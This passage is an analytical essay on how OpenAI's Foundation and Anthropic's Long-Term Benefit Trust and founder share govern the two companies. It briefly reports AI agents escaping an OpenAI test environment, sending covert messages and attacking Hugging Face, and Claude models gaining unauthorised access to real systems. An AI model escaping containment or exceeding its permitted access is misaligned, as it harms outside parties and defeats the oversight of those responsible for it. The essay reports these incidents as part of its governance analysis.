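He also seems to have little help. According to Not For Private Gain, there is no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to run its grants, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark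 may mean less than the coalition thinks. The description is still odd, because a committee of the Foundation can stop the company's products.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had resisted. This weakens a criticism that Weissman made when the deal closed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business. (Altman's dismissal in 2023 was a fairly large exception, though short-lived.) But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why. Delays that management accepts are also only a mild test of the committee's power, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if Altman refused one.

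### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain has pieced together the earlier warnings. In May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages that should have been impossible. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI realised that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

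Several of these decisions look like the kind the committee exists to oversee. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI had not answered a journalist's question about his views, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

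OpenAI became more cautious after the attack. In August it paused part of the training and testing of Astra, its next model, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety rules. It released Astra within days. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

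It is unclear who made these decisions. The committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably cleared Astra. In an essay at the end of November, Altman and Brockman cited the September pause as a costly safety decision by OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. "OpenAI" could mean management, the board or the committee. The committee may have demanded the pause and the shelving, approved them, or heard about them afterwards. If managers acted alone, both steps are evidence that they were cautious, but not that anyone could have made them stop.

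In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot judge the committee by that standard as long as OpenAI keeps the committee's requests and reasons private.

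On 16 November Bonta, who had accepted the new structure a year earlier, sued OpenAI over the attack under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards.

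The allegations are unproven, but the suit shows one way OpenAI differs from an ordinary public benefit corporation. The attorneys general can hold a charity accountable on the public's behalf, and one of them has now sued both the charity and the business it controls.

### Altman's position and outside investments

Altman is a co-founder, the chief executive and a director of both the Foundation and the company. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, so he holds no shares that could elect one. If the company's board chooses the chief executive, as is usual, five of its nine members could dismiss him.

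Altman's influence over the board is less formal. He and D'Angelo are the only directors left from before his dismissal in 2023. Taylor was on the slate that Altman proposed while negotiating his return, and the other eight joined later. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says that Altman selected the current board himself. That seems too strong, since Altman has one vote and D'Angelo was on the board before the crisis. But nobody has joined against the wishes of a majority that works closely with Altman, and directors chosen this way may be slow to act against him.

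Some of the pressure that reversed Altman's dismissal also remains. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. If Altman and his staff left for Microsoft, they could probably continue much of their work there.

Before the dismissal, Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The conflicts of interest that have since drawn scrutiny come from his stakes in other companies. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing a court filing, puts these at more than $2 billion across about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI. About two months after the recapitalisation, OpenAI signed a $20 billion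 contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings before a listing.

OpenAI needs chips and electricity, and these may be good contracts. But directors with no stake in the supplier should judge the terms, rather than a chief executive with a financial interest on both sides. The memorandum requires robust conflict-of-interest policies. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policies, so outsiders cannot check who approved the Cerebras contract or whether Altman and D'Angelo recused themselves.

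### A possible renegotiation before a listing

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Fried expects the Foundation's powers to be a problem for the sale of shares. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which he wrote with Idan Reiter, uses Ben & Jerry's dispute with its owner to argue that guardians of a mission can hurt investors and defeat their own purpose. He thinks OpenAI's directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023, because investors cannot remove them. He told Gioino that if the structure lowers the share price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

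Fried is guessing about the future when he worries that the Foundation could do too much, whereas Weissman and Not For Private Gain argue that it does too little. Both may be right, because the Foundation's legal powers are very wide but its current members show little sign of wanting to use them against management. Fried expects nothing drastic from them in the near term, but he argues that a structure has to work for decades, under people who are not yet known.

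In a copy of its own page on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI defends the structure by saying that the company can now raise capital and attract staff while keeping "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It adds that the Foundation's shares give it a direct interest in the company's growth. The governance claim is at least arguable in terms of formal powers, since a charity fills every seat on the company's board. The Foundation's stake, worth perhaps $190 billion, could let it do a great deal of good if the share price rises, but it also gives the Foundation a reason to avoid decisions that would make the price fall.

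OpenAI could not rewrite the deal alone, because the memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing. A proposal to weaken the Class N shares would also need the Foundation's approval, and California would have to receive 21 days' notice before that approval. The state's attorney general, Bonta, could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. The notice requirement does not give him a veto, though he has shown that he is willing to sue. Nine of the eleven people voting on the Foundation's consent would already have considered the proposal as directors of the company that wanted it.

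## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the directors it appoints

Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects most of the company's directors. The trustees are not directors themselves, and Anthropic says they have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company board that they appoint. Anthropic's structure avoids this overlap, which is the most obvious weakness of OpenAI's arrangement, but it also keeps the trustees further from the company's business.

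### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

Soon after Anthropic was founded, its 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic turned the committee into a trust. When it announced the Trust in 2023, the company described it as an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

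Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law serves an aim rather than particular people. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the Trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Trust has the same purpose as the company, and its trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. The Trust has seats for five trustees. A Delaware trust institution serves alongside them with narrow administrative duties, mainly to keep the Trust under Delaware law.

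A purpose trust still needs someone who can enforce it. The trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public. So if the trustees stopped caring about the mission, the parties with a clear right to sue them would be Anthropic and its investors, whom the Trust is partly meant to restrain. OpenAI's Foundation is a charity, so it also has to answer to state attorneys general.

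### What trustees do and what directors do

The Trust's Class T share lets it elect and remove the Class T directors but gives it no vote on other shareholder matters. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not block the release or, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They could try to persuade him and the board. If that failed, they could replace the directors they had elected, but they could not tell the new ones how to vote.

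Appointing directors is a slow way to influence a decision. A company can release a model within days, but the Trust had not filled its most recent board vacancy after more than four months. The threat of removal may work faster, since directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to listen to the Trust.

Anthropic intended some of this distance. In 2023 it said it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to deal with long-range matters, such as making sure the company's leaders had reasons to test for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. According to more recent announcements, the trustees also advise the board and management, but their advice is not binding.

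### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit did before 2023. Each trustee serves a one-year term so that the others regularly reconsider whether that person should stay. One drawback of short terms is that a trustee who causes conflict can lose the seat within a year if the others would rather avoid it.

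Press reports often say that Anthropic chooses the trustees. Kahn (2026), for example, writes in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Anthropic named the newest one. Legally, the trustees make that choice, but the mistake is understandable because they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Under the terms that Morley and colleagues describe, management has no veto, but the trustees know what the chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks of a candidate before they vote. When Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, joined the Trust, he said in Anthropic's announcement that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei had helped convince him that the company was serious. Daniela Amodei is a co-founder, the company's president and the chair of its board.

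Consultation is sensible, since trustees who could not work with the company would learn little from it. But consultation also makes the Trust less likely to pick someone the founders strongly dislike.

The trustees own no shares, so a higher share price does not make them richer, and the announcements of their appointments do not mention a fee. They could still have an indirect interest in the company. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations, and the founders have committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. A trustee whose employer might one day want a grant has a possible reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic and its founders.

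### What the trustees can find out

Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the Trust before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the September 2026 charter on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The notice gives the trustees time to object or to speak to their directors, but it does not let them block the step.

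A separate agreement lets the trustees ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This is a generous right for people who are not on the board, and "resources" could presumably include help from experts, but the trustees still have to work out what to ask for. Neither Morley and colleagues nor Anthropic's 2023 announcement mentions a right to attend board meetings, like the one Kolter has at OpenAI.

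When loops wrote in early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public. The charter suggests that the Trust is a party to the voting agreement, and loops speculates that the agreement may commit the Trust to electing directors in a certain way. Such a term would matter more than most of what Anthropic had announced about the Trust.

### From one seat to a majority

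The original board had five seats. The Trust was to elect one director at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. The company promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The board later grew to seven, so a majority required four directors instead of three.

| Director | Background | Joined the board | Who elected the director |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
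| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data-software company Confluent | May 2024 | The Trust |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official | 13 February 2026 | Not stated at the time |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | 14 April 2026 | The Trust |

Anthropic said that Narasimhan's arrival gave Trust-appointed directors a majority on the board. Under the charter, the Trust would gain the right to its last seat on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The majority came more than a year before the 2027 date, but it may have been late under the fundraising condition. Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024. If the board had made its determination by then, the Trust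 would have had the right to its last seat by July 2025, nine months before Narasimhan joined.

This does not prove that anyone broke the rules. The eight months ran from the board's decision, not from the day the money arrived, and the charter's definition of funds raised may have excluded some of it. The Trust may also have had the right to a seat for some time before it found someone to fill it. Still, the existing board decided when the eight months began, which gave it some influence over when it would lose control.

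The majority lasted 38 days, from when Narasimhan joined the board until Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026. Kreps's seat was still empty in early October, leaving six directors, three of them appointed by the Trust.

Anthropic has also been criticized for how it reached the figure in April. Its earlier announcements had credited the Trust with electing Kreps and Hastings, but Anthropic (2026) said only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board, without specifying who had elected Liddell. Two months later, the company claimed that the Trust's directors made up a majority of the seven-member board. That required four directors, and only three were publicly known to be the Trust's. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, concluded that Anthropic had counted Liddell as the Trust's after the fact. He later thought the fourth was more likely Daniela Amodei. That would have been far worse,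 because the company would have been counting one of its founders as a check on the founders.

The charter makes this second explanation unlikely. According to loops, it gave common stockholders two seats, which the Amodeis occupied, and preferred stockholders one, which Yasmin Razavi held. By elimination, Liddell was the Trust's appointee. This evidence is still indirect, since Anthropic amended the charter in September, five months after it claimed the majority.

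The Trust can now replace Liddell if he does badly, regardless of who first suggested him. But it still matters whether the trustees found him themselves or approved someone management wanted. Management had a reason to want him, because Anthropic was in a serious dispute with the Trump administration in 2026 and Liddell had worked in Trump's first White House. That does not show that management chose him. A sentence in the original announcement saying who proposed him would have settled the question.

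### Three directors or four

Reports on the listing disagree about whether the Trust elects three or four of the seven directors. Anthropic's prospectus says that the Class T directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized members". This term counts all seats, including vacant ones, so the Trust must have at least four. In early October, Kreps's seat was vacant, so the Trust had four seats but only three directors.

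HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors directly and only nominates a fourth, which may be another reason for the confusion. The fourth director cannot join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. HeadTopics used AI to help compile the article from a Canadian television report, so it is a weak source for a point of law. But its account is consistent with the prospectus, under which the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the Class T directors.

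It also fits what is known about the nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, explains that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and that Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. If HeadTopics is right, the Trust's majority allows a founder to sit on the committee whose consent the Trust needs to fill its fourth seat.

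The Trust could then be sure of only three directors out of seven. The other three seats depend on the general shareholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1%, so an empty fourth seat would benefit the founders. Under the September charter, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Amodei presumably could not have used that vote on a motion to dismiss him, but a tied motion would fail anyway.

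### From AI safety to security and economics

The trustees themselves have changed almost completely since 2023. Only Shah remains from the first five.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Global health charity | Since 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | From 2023, left before 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | From 2023, left before 2026 |
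| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security and foreign policy | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court judge | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
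| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

When Stubbs joined, one seat was still vacant. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the revised prospectus still provides for five trustees. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* had described the Trust in August as a four-person body, and Kingston wondered whether investors had voted to shrink it. The Trust has been short of trustees, with only three for part of 2026. Those three were choosing directors for a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May.

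One of the vacancies arose because Anthropic hired a trustee. Cuéllar left the trust on 4 August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei. For a little over six months before that, he had helped choose the directors who supervise her.

Cuéllar probably did not join the Trust with a job at Anthropic in mind. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in January, he was planning to move to Stanford University that summer. He also gave up his role as a trustee when he took the job, which was necessary to keep the Trust independent of management. But future trustees will know that a senior post at Anthropic can follow a term on the Trust, and a trustee who hopes for one has a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it. The Nasdaq test would not detect this, because it applies to directors and not to the people who elect them. A waiting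 period of a year or two between the roles would remove most of the problem.

### The Trust's record

The Trust's best-documented work is choosing people. It elected Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, and apparently Liddell, and it replaced most of its own members. In January, when Shah thanked Bahl and Robinson for their work, his only example was the appointment of Kreps and Hastings. Anthropic says in its announcements that the trustees also advise on risk, but does not name any decision that changed as a result.

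An unnamed source's word that the trustees gave good advice is much weaker evidence than a recorded vote, because it cannot show whether Anthropic would have acted differently without them. Good advice may leave no public trace, since trustees who embarrassed the company each time they persuaded it of something would soon stop hearing about its plans. One would expect Anthropic to consult them on decisions such as restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

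It is also unclear whether the trustees supported Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for testing and releasing models, or asked for changes to it. They probably had a chance to comment, because earlier versions of the policy had the board approve changes in consultation with the Trust. The Trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board at that point, since they held only three of its six seats even if Liddell is included.

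They had no majority in the summer either. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company later announced changes to its security and alignment work, and said it was planning an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. These steps are reasonable. The trustees or their directors may have pressed for them, or management may have taken them on its own to reassure customers and regulators before the listing. Cuéllar moved to his new job five days after the disclosure. Nothing suggests a connection, but his departure left three trustees to follow up the most serious safety failure the company had yet disclosed.

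The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard names its members as Narasimhan and Liddell, so the committee appears to consist only of directors the Trust appointed. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and companies must show a regulator that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. That experience is useful for deciding whether to release a model. Liddell has run the finances of very large companies. Neither has a background in AI research, and Narasimhan runs Novartis full-time. Hastings, another director appointed by the Trust, is the lead independent director.

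No public evidence about this committee is comparable to Kolter's testimony about the delays that OpenAI's committee requested. The Standard's report names the members of this committee but does not say whether they can stop a release or have ever tried to.

### A governance body or a safety body

The change in the Trust's membership has led to a more basic criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He expects it to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, so he thinks its membership will matter more with time. Kingston had made a similar point before Stubbs joined, saying that the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well but were weaker on the risk of losing control of AI. He noted one partial exception, Bernanke, who had endorsed *If Anyone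 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superhuman AI would probably be fatal to humanity.

Anthropic's own account of the Trust partly supports the criticism. In 2023 the company said that the Trust was needed because of "the potential for extreme events". Its prospectus still lists AI safety first among the fields in which the trustees are meant to have expertise, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in it. Christiano, who had made his career in AI safety, is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

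Anthropic had in effect already replied when it announced Fontaine's and Cuéllar's appointments, saying that the Trust's composition reflects how widely AI will affect the world, including global health and international security. This argument has some merit. The trustees' main job is to judge people, and a former central banker knows a good deal about institutions that must resist pressure from governments and markets. Anthropic also employs many safety researchers, so it may need another expert less than it needs someone senior enough to tell its chief executive that he is wrong.

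This would be a better answer if the trustees had appointed a safety specialist to the board. The four directors in the table above came from software, entertainment, finance and medicine. If Anthropic's managers tell the board that a model is safe to release, the Trust's directors have to rely on the company's staff or outside evaluators to know whether it is. Amodei is an AI researcher, so he will usually know more about technical questions than the people who are supposed to supervise him.

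A specialist might not have made much difference. Christiano and Matheny were early trustees, but both left before the Trust had a majority of the board. The trustees could easily test the idea by appointing a specialist now. In October they had two seats to fill, one among the trustees and the one Kreps had left on the board. They need only consult Anthropic before choosing a new trustee.

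## The Anthropic founders' 50.1% vote

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in the general vote, where one share, the Class F share, carries more votes than all the others combined. Anthropic created it for its stock-market listing on 19 November 2026. Founder LLC, a company whose only initial members are the seven co-founders, holds the share. This gives the founders a legal majority of the general vote, although they own less than a quarter of the Class A stock. By contrast, Sam Altman had no shareholder votes to use when OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, and he needed the support of his staff and Microsoft to get his job back.

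### How one share gets 50.1%

Most supervoting shares have a fixed number of votes, such as ten each. The founders' portion of the total then shrinks whenever the company issues new stock to other people. The Class F share has no fixed number. Its votes rise and fall with everyone else's, so that it always carries 50.1% of the total. If all the other shares together have V votes on a general matter and the Class F share has F votes, then:

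F / (F + V) = 0.501, which gives F = (0.501 / 0.499) × V, or about 1.004 × V.

Suppose there are 7.5 billion Class A shares with one vote each, roughly the number that the founders' reported percentages imply. The Class F share then carries about 7.53 billion votes, or 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes rise to about 8.53 billion, and it still has 50.1%. If its votes were fixed at 7.53 billion, it would fall to 47%.

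Founders with ordinary supervoting stock have a reason to be careful about issuing shares, because each issue reduces their control. Anthropic's founders can sell stock to pay for computing power or acquisitions without reducing their voting control. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the prospectus states that their voting rights do not depend on their economic stake and will not be diluted.

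The founders also vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express gives their holdings after the offering, in which each of them sold about 3.4 million shares.

| Founder | Role at Anthropic | Class A shares after the offering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 241.9 million |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | 238.0 million |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 240.8 million |
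| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 238.9 million |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 239.0 million |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 240.0 million |
| Christopher Olah | Head of interpretability research | 239.5 million |

Each holding carries about 1.6% of the total vote, or 11.2% for all seven. Together with the Class F votes, this gives the founders about 61% if they all vote the same way. The actual figure is slightly lower because each holding includes about 2.8 million options and restricted stock units, which carry no votes until they become shares.

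Financial Express points out that all Class A shareholders together have only 49.9% of the vote. That figure includes the founders' Class A shares, and outside shareholders have only about 39%. If they all supported a proposal that the founders opposed, it would still lose heavily. A proposal that gets only 20% of the total vote at an Anthropic annual meeting could therefore have the support of about half the outside votes.

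The founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. Doing so would not affect the Class F share unless they lost their places in Founder LLC as a result, and it may not always reduce their Class A votes. Dario Amodei's total includes 4.6 million shares owned by donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He has irrevocable proxies to vote those shares.

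### Seven votes inside Founder LLC

Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the Class F share. A majority of them directs the whole 50.1% vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing. Any four of the seven are enough on ordinary matters, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but some matters apparently need a larger majority.

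Founders who lose the vote inside Founder LLC cannot vote their portion of the share the other way, and can vote only their own Class A stock. If four founders want something that the other three and every outside shareholder oppose, the four win by about 56.5% to 43.5%, even though together they own about 13% of the Class A stock.

Dario Amodei has one of the seven founders' votes on how to use the Class F share, and his own shares add 1.6% of the general vote. He needs three other founders to elect a director or block a merger through the Class F share, so even with his sister's support he needs two more. Four of the others could use the share to vote him off the board, but they could not use it to dismiss him as chief executive, because that would normally take a majority of the directors.

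This limits his power, and The Straits Times contrasts it with the recent listing of SpaceX, which concentrated power with Elon Musk. It is less clear how often the other founders would oppose him. The seven left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. One of them is his sister, and the rest have senior jobs in a company he runs. Resignation was OpenAI staff's most effective threat in 2023, but a dissenting founder who quit Anthropic could also lose their place in Founder LLC, and their vote with it.

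As founders leave, fewer people may be able to control the 50.1% vote. If a majority of the remaining founders is always enough, a group of five needs three votes, but a group of three needs only two. Dario and Daniela Amodei could then direct the 50.1% by themselves if they were among the last three.

When the founders cannot produce a majority, the Class F share votes in proportion to the Class A vote, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a lawyer who works on company listings. If the Class A vote is 60% in favour and 40% against, the Class F share splits 60–40 as well, so the result is the same as it would have been without the share. The lawyer admires this rule and says it leaves the tie-breaker to the public. This is slightly overstated, since the founders hold about 22% of the Class A stock, but if they are evenly divided, their shares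 largely cancel out and the other shareholders decide.

Benjamin Mann has no vote in Founder LLC, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the prospectus says he is "often referred to as a co-founder". Whatever the reason, leaving him out gives Founder LLC an odd number of members, whereas eight founders could have split four against four.

### What the share decides

In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, published on the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026) compared the founders' 50.1% vote with the Trust's majority of the board and asked who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The answer depends on which decision is being made.

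| Decision | What the founders can do with the Class F share |
| --- | --- |
| Three of the seven board seats | Elect the directors |
| The Trust's four seats | Nothing, since the Trust elects these directors |
| Shareholder proposals | Pass or defeat them |
| A merger that the board supports | Approve or block it in the general vote |
| A merger that the board opposes | Nothing, because a merger needs the board's approval first |
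| The choice of chief executive | Nothing directly, if the board chooses |
| The release of a model | Nothing directly, since this is for managers and the board |

The Amodeis hold two of the three seats decided by the general vote. As of late September, the filing had not named a director for the third. Whoever fills it will be a founder-appointed director, even if they pass Nasdaq's independence test.

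The preferred stock held by investors who backed Anthropic before it went public had carried a board seat. The new arrangement lists only the Trust's four seats and the three in the general vote, so investors no longer seem to have a seat they can fill without the founders' agreement.

The founders' vote also protects the company from a hostile buyer. A buyer can normally bypass an unwilling board with a tender offer, an offer to buy stock directly from shareholders. At Anthropic, someone who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure could make unwanted mergers, tender offers and attempts to remove directors more difficult, UA.News reports.

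Much of the founders' voting power is the power to block decisions. A merger needs approval from the board, where the Trust has most of the seats, and from a shareholder vote that the founders control, so either group can stop it. But the founders' Class F share does not give them a majority of the board or let them give orders to the directors whom the Trust elects. Mowshowitz writes that the founders will largely run Anthropic "indefinitely" through the share. That overstates what the share does by itself, but it is more plausible given that the founders already manage the company and can overrule the Trust if the employees support them.

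### A late addition

Anthropic did not originally plan to list with a founder share. The lawyer writing in Legal 500 compared the seven drafts of the prospectus that the company published. The first confidential draft had no founder share and left control with the Trust. A later amendment added the Class F share.

By late September Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the change. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes the plan as heavily modelled on Palantir, a data-analysis company whose founders' votes are also separate from their economic interest. According to UA.News, Anthropic said its structure had no direct precedent among public companies. Both descriptions may be fair, since the founder share could follow Palantir's example while its combination with a trust that elects most of the board is new.

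The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explained the plan by saying the founders' economic stake alone would give them only a limited voice after the listing. But they would have had about 22% of the Class A votes, a large bloc in a company with many shareholders. They would often have been on the winning side, though other investors could have outvoted them.

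The shareholders presumably agreed, because the prospectus of 26 October presents the founder share as settled. Their approval is some evidence that people with money at stake found the terms acceptable. It is weaker evidence that they liked the founder share itself, since they were also waiting for a listing that would let them sell their stock.

The lawyer in Legal 500 thinks Anthropic got the timing right. People who buy stock after the company has disclosed the founders' control know about it and can pay less for their shares. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried to strengthen its founders' control seven years after its listing, and its founders are now in litigation in Delaware's Court of Chancery. This is a persuasive defence of Anthropic's treatment of new investors, but a lower share price does not help people who own no stock and may be harmed by the company's decisions.

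The same lawyer suggests that Anthropic issued the share just before the offering so that it would count as a controlled company from the start of trading. But UA.News also reports that this status comes from the Trust's right to elect most of the board, so Anthropic would probably have qualified for the exemptions anyway.

Even under the first draft, which did not include the founders' Class F share, public shareholders could not have taken over the board, because the Trust would still have elected most of it, or forced through a merger that the board opposed. But they could have voted the Amodeis off the board, chosen the third director, passed shareholder proposals or refused a merger that the directors wanted. The Class F share gave the founders the deciding vote on these questions. Apart from votes to change the Trust itself, the share therefore does less to protect Anthropic's mission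 from investors, and more to protect the founders' own seats, than one might expect from the 50.1% figure.

### Stewardship and the objections to it

Anthropic's stated reason for the founders' 50.1% vote is that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors who want quick returns might press the company to release models sooner or sell them more widely, and the founders' vote makes that pressure easier to resist. The Straits Times reports that the prospectus gives examples of money Anthropic has already passed up. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators so it could spend its computing power on research and safety.

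These examples support the claim that the founders will sometimes put other things ahead of revenue. They do not show that the founders needed 50.1% of the vote to do so, because Anthropic made these choices before the Class F share existed. The company could reasonably reply that its private investors chose to back an unusual company and that public shareholders may be less patient, though nobody has yet been able to test this.

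Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of their stock. Protos adds that Class A shareholders have to trust the founders' stewardship because their votes cannot change it, though they can sell their shares. Before the listing, KSL.com's version of *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Reuters report on the filing, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders' control therefore does not seem to have deterred many buyers, although nobody knows what the company would have been worth without it.

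*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) objects more broadly that a small group's judgement about safety, access and acceptable uses may shape the Claude models for years. Buying stock or a subscription gives people little influence over those decisions. The article accepts, however, that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns.

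Shareholders sometimes care about more than money, although the case for the founder share also tends to assume they don't. The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders raised child safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, while the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the same issue. The shareholders were warning about harm to the public, and listening to them might also have saved Meta a good deal of money. At Anthropic, a similar proposal would fail if four founders opposed it, even if every other shareholder voted in favour.

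The founders may still heed good proposals. Shareholder votes are visible even when they fail, and a company that promotes itself as responsible would be embarrassed if most of its outside investors asked it to act more responsibly. But this pressure works only if the founders care about the embarrassment, and they could disregard it for as long as the Class F share lasts.

### How the founders' control ends

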